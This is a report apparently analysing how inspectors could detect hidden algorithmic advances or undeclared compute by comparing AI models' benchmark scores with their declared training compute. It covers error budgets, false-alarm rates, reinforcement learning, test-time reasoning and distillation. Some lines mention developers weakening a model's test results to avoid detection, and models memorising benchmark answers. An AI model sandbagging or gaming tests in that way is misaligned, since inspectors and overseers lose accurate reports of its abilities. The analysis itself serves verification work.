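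The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Newer collections like UltraFineWeb draw on far more of the internet and use better filters, such as a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

The two factors multiply to 44 over six years, or a factor of about 1.9 a year. This is well below the factor of 6 from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, but the experiments covered only pretraining, with public methods and data.

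Patel and Han caution that the balance may differ in large models. Poor text crowds out useful text in a small model because its capacity is limited. A large model can absorb far more text, so filtering heavily may make it worse, since the remaining text has to be repeated many times. They also think new model designs are valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible, a benefit that a comparison of small runs can't measure.

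Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, doubts that most progress comes from data. The evidence includes a public competition to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible on fixed data, where efficiency has improved about 1.6 times a year relative to 2019. Modern copies of GPT-2 need much less training text than the original, but OpenAI probably repeated its text many times, while the copies mostly use each passage once. Gundlach suspects that text quality accounts for only a factor of 2 to 4, and that the rest comes from using the text better.

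Better data raises b just as a better training method does, so the residual can't separate them. Whether better data should count as a hidden algorithmic advance depends on the purpose of the analysis. If the purpose is to know how much capability a given amount of compute can produce, better data has to count. If the purpose is to learn about techniques that could spread, the kind of data matters, because a rival could copy a filtering technique from a short description but could not reproduce a private archive that way. Distillation is a separate case because it draws on another training run. An agreement that requires states to disclose "algorithmic advances" should specify which of these it covers.

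### What a public curve leaves out

An analyst needs a model's training compute to place it on the curve, but the leading closed developers have usually kept that figure private. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues innovations from the Llama and DeepSeek models, so it also leaves out those that exist only inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

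Mertens and colleagues included some closed models by using outside estimates of their size and training data. Their regression implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are roughly 9 to 13 times as efficient as small developers, but the standard errors are so large that the three companies may have no advantage. Outside estimates can also be biased, and Anthropic has disclosed that people often overestimate its training compute. If analysts assign too much compute to closed models, the curve will be too low, and a leading developer that declares its compute honestly will seem to have done unusually well.

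Missing models can also distort the estimated rate of progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges that OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute. The analysis lacked a good estimate for o1, so it started from Grok 3, which probably made the later fall in the compute needed to reach that level look steeper.

Leading developers have knowledge that they don't publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators internal evidence, then redacted most of what they had found most informative. It said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

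Suppose every leading developer has found a method that triples efficiency and none has published it. With k = 0.168, each developer's models will score about 0.18 points above a curve fitted to models without the method. An inspector who examined only one developer might conclude that it alone had found such a method, although the other leading developers had too.

A regulator that can demand compute figures, such as the European AI Office, could fit a second curve to the leading developers' confidential declarations. Each developer would look ordinary against this curve, and the distance between the two curves would indicate how far ahead they are as a group. The second curve alone would not reveal a hidden advance that they all had, and false declarations would distort it.

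A developer that is catching up can also look like an innovator. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) discusses a Claude model that scored above the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic had previously lagged on that index, so Todd suggests that it may have caught up, or may have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Accurate compute figures would help test the second explanation, but they would not show whether a more efficient developer had invented something or learned what its rivals already knew.

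## How large must the gap be before it means anything?

Honest developers' models also miss the reference curve. A developer may be unusually efficient, may have miscounted its operations, or may have a model that happens to suit the tests. Nobody seems to have measured how far leading models with honestly declared compute usually fall from the curve. The alternative to such a measurement is an error budget, which lists the things that could move the residual and estimates how much each one moves it. The earlier example can serve as a test case. Its residual of 0.30 points against an up-to-date curve makes the model look six times as efficient as expected.

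### The error budget

The capability score is an estimate, and Epoch AI publishes a confidence interval for nearly every model in its index. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 ECI points, with an interval from 149.0 to 157.0. The 20 ECI points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to 0.84 points on the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. On that scale, GPT-5.2's interval is about 0.34 points wide, slightly more than the residual in the example. If it is a 90% interval, the standard error is about 0.10 points. Scores for older models are much less certain. The smallest of Meta's first Llama models, whose family helped to determine the slope k, has an interval 35 ECI points wide.

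Part of this uncertainty comes from patchy public test results. An inspector who runs every test on the declared model under the same conditions should get a more precise score than Epoch AI can. The reference models' results will still have gaps unless the inspector retests those models too.

An honest declaration of compute should be fairly accurate. The European Commission (2025) covers hardware-based and architecture-based estimates in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that both must be accurate to within 30%. With k = 0.168, a 30% error changes the residual by at most 0.06 points.

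The compute figures behind the reference curve are often worse, because many are outside estimates. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Its figure for xAI's Grok 4 depends on a guess that reinforcement learning took between 10% and 100% as much compute as pretraining. Independent errors partly cancel out over many reference models, but errors don't cancel out if the estimates are too high for every closed model. Epoch AI derived some of its figures, such as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, from benchmark scores. An inspector has to keep these off the reference curve, because a model whose compute was estimated from its score will always seem to perform as expected.

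The slope k matters when the declared model used more compute than the reference models. Its standard deviation across the three Llama families is about 0.04. At ten times the reference models' compute, that uncertainty adds about 0.10 points of error. The same error affects every large model, so a wrong slope could make all of them look suspicious at once.

Developers also differ in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues estimated how many times more each of ten major developers gets from its compute than small developers do. The estimates range from 2.3 for DeepSeek to 60.5 for Microsoft, with a standard deviation of roughly a factor of 3. Some of that spread is noise, because the individual estimates are imprecise.

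If these errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. The table combines three of them, using illustrative round numbers. The factor of 2 for compute allows for errors in both the declaration and the curve.

| Source of error | One standard deviation, in points | As a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| Compute figures | 0.12 | 2 |
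| Efficiency of developers | 0.18 | 3 |
| Combined | 0.24 | 4.2 |

The residual of 0.30 is only 1.25 standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one in ten models with honestly declared compute would show at least a sixfold gap. Extending the curve to ten times the compute of the reference models would raise the combined factor from 4.2 to 4.7.

Better measurement would have limited benefit, because most of the uncertainty comes from real differences between developers. With an error-free capability score and compute figures accurate to 30%, the combined uncertainty would still be a factor of about 3.1, which would make the sixfold gap 1.6 standard deviations.

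### Differences within one company

An inspector could try to remove those differences by comparing a model with earlier ones from the same developer, but one developer's models also vary widely in efficiency. After allowing for compute, release period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. If efficiency follows a log-normal distribution, one standard deviation is a factor of about 4.3. On MATH Level 5, a test of difficult mathematics, the ratio was 186, which implies a standard deviation of nearly a factor of 8.

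These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Each comes from a single test and includes errors in scores and compute that the error budget already counts. The data also include many small models and leave out reasoning models. If the figures are taken at face value, though, a factor of 4.3 within developers and a factor of 3 between them combine to a factor of 6. The sixfold gap would then be one standard deviation, and about one in six honestly declared models would exceed it.

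Some of the variation is due to chance. According to Choshen and colleagues, training the same model again from different random starting values can change its loss by up to 3.5%. Mistakes can have a larger effect. The developers of the open Pythia family released a second version of its 6.9-billion-parameter model after correcting inconsistencies in their code, and the two versions' losses differ by 40%. If reference models contain flaws like that, a competently trained model will look better than it should.

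Large gaps also occur among the leading developers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that difference were a month of ordinary progress, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, every year.

### Weaknesses of the tests

The error budget assumes that the only error in the score is random noise. Tests can also be wrong in ways that more testing of the same kind won't fix.

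According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models get nearly everything right. The S-shaped curve relating test results to capability is then almost flat. On a test with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.04 points of capability, but going from 95% to 96% corresponds to 0.23 points, or a fourfold change in compute. A few questions with wrong answer keys could produce that difference. Combining many tests reduces the problem, because results on the flat part of the curve have little influence on the overall score. Epoch AI also calculates a separate score for a field such as mathematics only if the model gets between 5% and 95% on at least two tests in that field.

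When most tests saturate, the larger danger is missing an advance. The best models all score near the top, so a model with a much better method can score only slightly higher than the rest. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a similar problem, in which the estimate of an AI system's ability is the highest level that any test detects. Weak coverage at the top therefore leads to underestimates and late warnings. The paper recommends dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and considerably harder ones.

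Test questions can also leak into training data. A model that would otherwise score 50% on every test will score 57.5% if it has memorised the answers to 15% of the questions. On tests with a slope of 1, that adds 0.30 points, enough to produce the entire sixfold gap. On tests with a slope of 3, the model would have to memorise the answers to 42% of the questions to gain as much.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to particular tests. It counted a benchmark as "optimised for" if at least one of eight major developers had published a result on it. It then estimated each model's capability separately from nine optimised-for benchmarks and ten others, all created since 2024. The estimates were 0.12 points higher on the optimised-for benchmarks. When the benchmarks were split at random many times, differences at least this large appeared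 in about 22% of the splits on average, so the evidence for tuning is weak. If the effect is real, it is about as large as the gain from doubling compute.

If benchmark scores were inflated equally for every model, the reference curve would rise too and the residual would not change. Inflation distorts the residual when it differs between developers, and Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune more aggressively to benchmarks. An inspector can check for memorised answers by writing new questions of similar difficulty and keeping them private. If the residual disappears on the new questions, the model had probably seen the old ones.

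Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may be very capable in its own field and still get a low overall score, so an inspector might want to calculate a residual for each field. But each additional comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If one in ten honestly declared models exceeds the threshold in any given field, and the results in four fields are independent, about a third of these models will exceed it in at least one field. Mertens and colleagues found a wide spread on MATH Level 5, which suggests that a threshold for mathematics alone would have to be higher.

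### Does a point always mean the same thing?

Subtracting a predicted score from a measured one assumes that a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Degrees Celsius have this property, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. Someone who gets six questions right on a mathematics test is probably better at the subject than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

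Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis replies that the spacing comes from the statistical model. Its S-shaped curve makes a step from 27% to 50% on a test equal to one from 50% to 73%, and a different curve would space the AI models differently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the results about as well as the S-shaped curve.

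Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem because it doesn't change the broad picture. The larger worry is that people design tests to separate the models they currently have. Many of the benchmarks added since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Lewis calculates that these newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so part of the recent models' lead could come from the change in tests. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if the newer tests were simply sharper and the index correctly accounted for that.

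A rough scale may be enough for an inspector. Lewis accepts that a higher score usually means a better model, and that people can often tell a large gap from a small one. An inspector can also estimate equivalent compute from the order of the models alone, by finding recent models that score about the same as the declared model, looking up how much compute they used, and dividing that by the declared compute. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change which models match. Lewis also accepts that effective compute can measure how many times more efficient one model is than another, though not how many times more capable.

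Ranking works only when comparable models exist. If the declared model outscores every reference model, the inspector has to extend the curve, which requires the slope k and equal spacing after all. Lewis's objection is therefore most serious for record-setting models, which inspectors are likely to care about most. Ranking also doesn't solve the problem of changing tests, because new benchmarks that favour one developer's strengths can change the order.

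### Experiments on detecting an acceleration

No published experiment tests how reliably residuals reveal hidden methods. The closest evidence comes from attempts to detect when AI progress as a whole speeds up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried this on simulated data, where the researchers knew the right answer.

The researchers generated models whose capability rose by about 0.55 points a year until a chosen date and then rose faster. In a typical setup, 600 models appeared over ten years, and they scored each on a random quarter of 30 tests. They estimated capabilities from the test results alone and fitted a line with one bend to the best models. They counted a detection when the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio.

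With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. Larger accelerations made surprisingly little difference to the delay. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did, which suggests that an algorithmic advance known to a single developer would take longer to detect.

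The researchers then ran the method on simulated histories with no acceleration. It falsely reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They concluded that the method can pick out possible accelerations for investigation but needs other evidence to confirm them.

On real data, the method placed a bend in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. This 1.95-fold acceleration is just short of the twofold threshold, so the method would not have flagged it. Epoch AI's separate estimate of the speed-up in the same month has a 90% interval from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Even with hindsight, the interval for the date of the bend spans 17 months, from March 2023 to August 2024.

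Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the same question using four measures: its own index, METR's time horizon (the length of the tasks that models complete half the time), a combined mathematics score, and a score based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each predicted the later part. The first three measures showed clear acceleration. The best description was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a sudden jump between them. Reasoning models progressed two to three times as fast as the others.

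WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. Epoch AI cautions that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Lewis thinks the change in tests may explain why several measures appear to speed up together, and considers the steady WeirdML result consistent with that.

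All these experiments test for a change in the trend over time. They don't account for training compute, so they can't show whether a model did better than expected for its compute. If every developer suddenly doubled its rate of spending on compute, progress might accelerate without any model having a positive residual. One developer could also hide a method worth a factor of six in a small model without affecting the trend in the best scores.

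Anthropic makes a similar comparison with its own models. A comment on the post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 points above the trend in its capability index, which was within the error bars. The trend, based on eight earlier models, rose by 13.6 points a year, so the difference was worth about a month of progress. The comparison doesn't measure how much compute the model needed.

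### How many flags would be right?

When few developers are hiding an advance, even a test that catches most hidden advances can produce mostly false flags. Suppose 20 developers each declare a model and one of them is hiding an advance. The test has an 80% chance of flagging that model and a 38% chance of flagging each honest one. On average it produces 0.8 correct flags and 19 × 0.38 = 7.2 false ones, so only about one flag in ten is correct.

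Both rates are illustrative. The 38% comes from the simulation of trends over time, and the 80% is an assumption. The calculation can also use the error budget, which implies a false-alarm rate for any threshold. The next table assumes that the hidden advance is worth a factor of 6, that honest models scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 4.2, and that the model with the advance would otherwise have scattered in the same way.

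| Flag any model that looks more efficient by a factor of | Honest models flagged, out of 19 | Chance of catching the hidden advance | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 69% | 14% |
| 6 | 2.0 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 36% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 20% | 37% |

No threshold reliably catches a hidden advance without also flagging innocent developers. At a threshold of a factor of 3, the inspector has a two-in-three chance of catching the guilty developer but also questions about four innocent ones. At a factor of 20, the inspector questions few innocent developers but misses the hidden advance four times out of five. A developer that deliberately weakened its model's test results would lower the chance of detection further.

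The results also depend on how common hidden advances are. If ten of the 20 developers had one, about five in six flags would be right at a threshold of 6. That assumption may be realistic if any unpublished method counts, because leading developers keep methods private. But the inspector would then learn little from a flag that wasn't already obvious. The comparison is more useful for finding something rare and large, such as a method that breaks an agreement, but most flags are false when hidden advances are rare.

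### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed advance would do. A false alarm takes up time, may require an honest developer to reveal trade secrets, and can damage trust between states. After enough false alarms, people may stop taking flags seriously. A missed advance could let a developer or state build models far beyond what an agreement was meant to allow.

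With one hidden advance among 20 models and the same error budget, a model showing exactly a sixfold gap has about a 10% chance of being the one with the advance. Questioning its developer is worthwhile if missing a real advance would be at least nine times as bad as a needless inquiry. The threshold for questioning depends on this ratio. If a miss is five times as bad, the inspector should flag models that look at least 11 times as efficient as expected. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 2.3. At 100 times, even a model with no residual would be worth a question, so the inspector might as well question every developer.

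These thresholds are only as reliable as the assumed error budget and base rate, but they show why it matters so much how burdensome the first inquiry is. If a flag automatically triggers a public accusation or a search of a data centre, the threshold has to be high, and the comparison will miss most advances worth a factor of 6. If it leads only to a private request for the parameter and token counts, or a retest with new questions, the inspector can accept flagging several honest developers for every dishonest one.

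## How much capability comes from outside the declared training run?

The error budget treats differences between developers as scatter, but some have known causes that an inspector may be able to measure. These include reinforcement learning, long reasoning during the test, software tools and distillation. A declaration of training compute covers only some of this.

### Reinforcement learning

The best measurement of what post-training can add comes from comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses are 0.904 and 0.902, so they predicted text about equally well before post-training, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a capability index and o3 scores 149. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Kaplan later compared them with the capability scores.

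The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic took the method and much of the data from Epoch AI and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, so scores on the two indices are not interchangeable. Claude Fable 5 scores 169.9 on Anthropic's index and 162.5 in Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*. A year earlier, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* scored the same OpenAI models separately and put them in the same order. The last column below uses that paper's average slope, k = 0.168, to convert each model's lead over GPT-4o into a multiple of compute.

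| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | *Rosetta Stone* score | Equivalent compute, relative to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 | 7 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 | 21 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 | 82 |

By this measure, o3 performs as if OpenAI had trained GPT-4o with about 80 times as much compute. Using the slopes from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 instead gives multiples of 40 and nearly 480. OpenAI is unlikely to have used anything close to that much compute on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used an estimated 20% or so of the compute budget for DeepSeek's R1, and guesses for Grok 4 ranged from 10% to 100% of its pretraining compute. Even at 100%, reinforcement learning would only double the total compute, which corresponds to a gain of 0.12 points on the reference curve. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is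 0.74 points, so even a complete and honest declaration of compute would leave most of it unexplained.

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a much lower score. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Similarly, according to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Each company measures loss on its own data, so Anthropic's losses are not comparable with OpenAI's. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

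OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that more compute kept improving results in reinforcement learning, as it had in pretraining. For o3, OpenAI increased both training compute and reasoning during use by another factor of ten, apparently relative to o1.

The effect of such an increase on the residual depends on how much reinforcement learning the developer was already doing. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, o3 is 0.23 points above o1. As an invented example, if reinforcement learning took 2% as much compute as pretraining for o1 and 20% for o3, total training compute would rise by only 18%. The curve would attribute 0.03 points to that rise, and the remaining 0.20 would look like an algorithmic advance equivalent to 3.3 times as much compute. If the share had instead gone from 20% to 200%, total compute would rise 2.5-fold and the apparent advance would shrink to a factor of 1.6.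 Reinforcement learning therefore distorts the comparison most when it is a small part of training compute and growing quickly.

Reinforcement learning compute is also harder to count than pretraining compute. The usual figure of six operations per parameter per token applies when the model reads a token and learns from it. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write its attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the developer discards three attempts out of four, each token used for learning takes eight operations per parameter to produce and six more to learn from. One honest developer might therefore declare 14 operations per parameter for each of these tokens, while another leaves out the writing and declares 6.

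Compute used for reinforcement learning also has different effects from compute used for pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model can learn at most about 16 bits from one token of pretraining text. A pass-or-fail mark in reinforcement learning provides at most one bit, and the model may generate thousands of tokens before receiving it. Yet those few bits have greatly improved performance on mathematics and programming tests. A single FLOP total doesn't show how the developer divided its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

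### Reasoning during the test

A developer can use compute to train a better model or to let a weaker one work longer on each question. The 289-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took 10^25 FLOP to train. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 6 × 10^15 FLOP, ignoring the extra compute needed for long texts. A test of 1,000 questions would then take 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the training compute. If the model reasoned for 100 times as long, the test would still take less than 0.01% of the training compute.

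For a company with many users, answering a billion questions at this length would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half the training compute. The company therefore has good reason to train a better model that needs less time per answer. A state that wants answers to a few difficult questions has much less reason to do so.

Willison (2024) quotes early results for o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7% within the organisers' $10,000 limit on compute, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. On a test with a slope of 3, that improvement equals 0.27 points, the same gain as from five times the training compute. OpenAI would have declared the same training compute in both cases.

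Much smaller differences can also change a ranking. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. They also cite recursive self-aggregation, in which a model writes many solutions and repeatedly combines them. This let a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting.

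Goemans and colleagues note that longer reasoning did little for earlier models. Reinforcement learning made it useful, so the gains from the two are difficult to separate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a partial test, because users can switch its extended reasoning off. Ho and Berg compared it with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed about half of the improvement to reinforcement learning and half to longer reasoning. But even with extended reasoning off, the new model wrote out about twice as much working as the old one, so some of the gain they credited to reinforcement learning may have come from the extra working.

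OpenAI's charts for o1 allow a rough comparison between inference-time compute and reinforcement-learning compute. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The line for reinforcement-learning compute was only half as steep, so on that trend a developer would need 10,000 times more of it to get the same improvement. An inspector who lets one model reason for longer than the others can easily create a score difference that the model's developer could hardly have afforded to produce through training.

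### Tools and private data

Developers also build software around a model, called a scaffold, that lets the model use tools, check its work or divide a task among several copies of itself. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown, exploitable security flaw. A scaffold costs little compared with pretraining, and others can copy it freely once they know how it is built. A compute declaration would not include the work of designing it.

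Private data can matter even more. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. With k = 0.168, that is 1.16 points, more than the gap between GPT-4o and o3. However, specialised data mainly helps in its own field, so an overall score would rise much less. Goemans and colleagues are thinking partly of governments, which could combine a model with classified expertise or undisclosed software vulnerabilities. They consider such gains very hard to estimate because outsiders have no access to the material.

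Scaffolds and private data can mislead an inspector in either direction. The declared model will look unusually efficient if the inspector tests it with better tools than were used on the reference models. If the inspector tests it without the developer's powerful scaffold, the score will understate what the developer can do. The same happens if the inspector tests it without restricted data that the developer supplies only while using the model.

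Published comparisons involve uneven test conditions. On Anthropic's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but 机器之心 points out that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. If a point on that index represents the same multiple of compute as it did between GPT-4o and o3, Claude's three-point lead corresponds to about 1.8 times the compute. Better test conditions might explain some or all of that lead.

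Testing every model with the same scaffold would help, though models differ in how much they benefit from one. According to Goemans and colleagues, basic tools and prompting methods add less as models improve, while elaborate systems of agents can add more when the underlying model is very capable. An inspector who uses an elaborate scaffold could therefore widen the gap between a leading model and weaker reference models, and mistake the difference for better training.

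### Learning from another model

In distillation, another company may have used most of the relevant compute. Suppose a company uses 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Ten billion of those tokens are worked solutions from a teacher model with 500 billion parameters, which another company trained with 10^26 FLOP. Generating the solutions took only about 10^22 FLOP.

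| What the inspector counts | Total FLOP | Rise in the predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 1.80 × 10^24 | none |
| Also the writing of the solutions | 1.81 × 10^24 | 0.001 points |
| Also the teacher's training | 1.02 × 10^26 | 0.68 points |

The first two totals add little or no compute for what the student gains from the teacher's training, so the student looks very efficient. With the third, the student would have to perform like a model trained with more than 50 times its own compute just to look average. If 50 companies learned from the same teacher, the inspector would also count the teacher's training 50 times. A fair figure lies in between, but it depends on how much the student learned from the teacher's solutions, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

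The EU AI Act's recital and the Joint Research Centre's study differ on whether to count the compute used to write the solutions. In this example, the choice changes the total by 0.6%. It matters far more if a developer has a large model rewrite its entire training set. If the teacher had written all 10 trillion tokens, it would have used 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the compute used to train the student.

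Even a record-setting model, which has no better public model to learn from, could have learned from an unreleased one. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had an internal model in November 2026 that scored 186.3 on its index, nearly seven points above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. If a developer used a model like that as a teacher and declared compute only for released models, the student would look remarkably efficient to an inspector who didn't know about the teacher.

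Including distilled models among the reference models also raises the curve, so a developer that trained without a teacher looks less efficient than it is, and a real advance becomes harder to see. An inspector would do better to leave out known distilled models, but developers do not always disclose what they trained on. Web text now also contains a good deal of writing by AI models, so some distillation is unintentional.

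### Correcting for these gains

The easiest correction is to give every model the same number of tokens to answer each question. This would remove advantages like DeepSeek-V3.2's, but it would not equalize compute, because a token from a model with 400 billion active parameters takes 100 times as many operations as one from a model with 4 billion. Models also split text differently, so the same explanation may take one model more tokens than another. And a model with better reinforcement learning will still make better use of the same number of tokens.

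Testing at a single reasoning budget can also hide an advance that appears only at larger budgets, so the inspector would learn more by comparing results at several. The largest budget should reflect what the inspector is worried about, since a state could afford far more reasoning per question than an ordinary user. Goemans and colleagues observe that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model over a given period, because the most a model can do is so hard to determine.

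The inspector could instead ask for the base model, from before post-training, and compare its score or loss with its pretraining compute. This removes the effects of reinforcement learning, long reasoning and most scaffolds, but not the effects of better pretraining data, including any synthetic text from a teacher model. The developer has to provide the base model, which it may never have released, and base models are awkward to test because they have not been trained to follow instructions. The reference curve would probably also be noisier, given what Zhang and colleagues found about scores straight after pretraining.

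Declaring compute by stage would let the inspector give pretraining and reinforcement learning separate slopes:

C = b + k₁ ln(pretraining compute) + k₂ ln(reinforcement-learning compute)

If OpenAI did use ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1, the 0.23-point gap between them implies a k₂ of about 0.10. This estimate comes from one pair of models from one company, and some of the gain came from longer reasoning. A usable value would require several models with the same pretraining and different amounts of reinforcement learning.

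The boundary between training stages may also move. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that under a cap on pretraining, laboratories would turn to smaller base models with very intensive reinforcement learning, and might move ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement-learning stage. A declaration that lists compute by stage would then need to define each stage by what the model does during it. It would still leave out the compute used for experiments.

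For distillation, the inspector can ask which models supplied training data, how many tokens each generated and how much compute their developers used to train them. The inspector could then calculate the residual with and without the teacher's training compute. If the student still looks unusually efficient with all of that compute included, distillation is unlikely to explain the result. In most cases, the student will look efficient without the teacher's compute and inefficient with it, so the inspector will have only a range. A developer that used a rival's model without permission has little reason to answer truthfully, and the rival may not want to reveal its own compute.

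### When is post-training the hidden advance?

These corrections are based on the assumption that gains after pretraining distort the comparison, which is true for an inspector looking for undeclared chips. A developer with an excellent reinforcement-learning method can reach a high score using only the compute it declared, and the inspector wants to rule out that explanation.

The same gain may be exactly what an inspector looking for undisclosed methods wants to detect. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024 without publishing its training method, and DeepSeek published a working recipe for R1 the following month. If an inspector had used GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as the reference and assumed equal training compute, o1's lead of 0.51 points would have implied a 21-fold gap. Seven months of ordinary progress accounts for 0.17 points, which leaves a gap of about sevenfold,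 or 1.4 standard deviations on the earlier error budget. About one in twelve honestly declared models would show a gap that large by chance, so flagging o1 would have been correct but based on weak evidence. A test of the base model would have cleared OpenAI, because o1 and GPT-4o had the same pretraining loss.

Gains from reinforcement learning can also come without a new method. A developer may spend more compute on a published one, which a declaration of compute by training stage should reveal, or it may have better tasks to train on. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks used to train its models. A rival that learned Anthropic's training method would still have to build or buy comparable tasks, so such a collection raises the same question of definition as a private archive of pretraining text.

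An inspector who wants to detect another advance like o1 has to include the effects of post-training in the main score. Measuring the base model as well helps explain the result. If the finished model has a large residual and the base model has none, the cause is probably reinforcement learning, distillation during post-training or the way the inspector ran the test. If both models have a large residual, better pretraining methods, better data and undeclared compute all become more likely.

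## Is pretraining loss a better measure than test scores?

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning and without tools or long reasoning, so much of what distorts test scores cannot affect it. The model only has to predict text that someone else has written. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "chocolate" gets a probability of 50%, the loss for that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At 25%, it is 1.39. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over all the tokens in a test text.

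Scaling laws also predict loss more directly than they predict test scores, and loss doesn't saturate the way exam scores do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

OpenAI's disclosure in November 2026 is a good test of how much an inspector could learn from loss.

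### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured them all on the same sample of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

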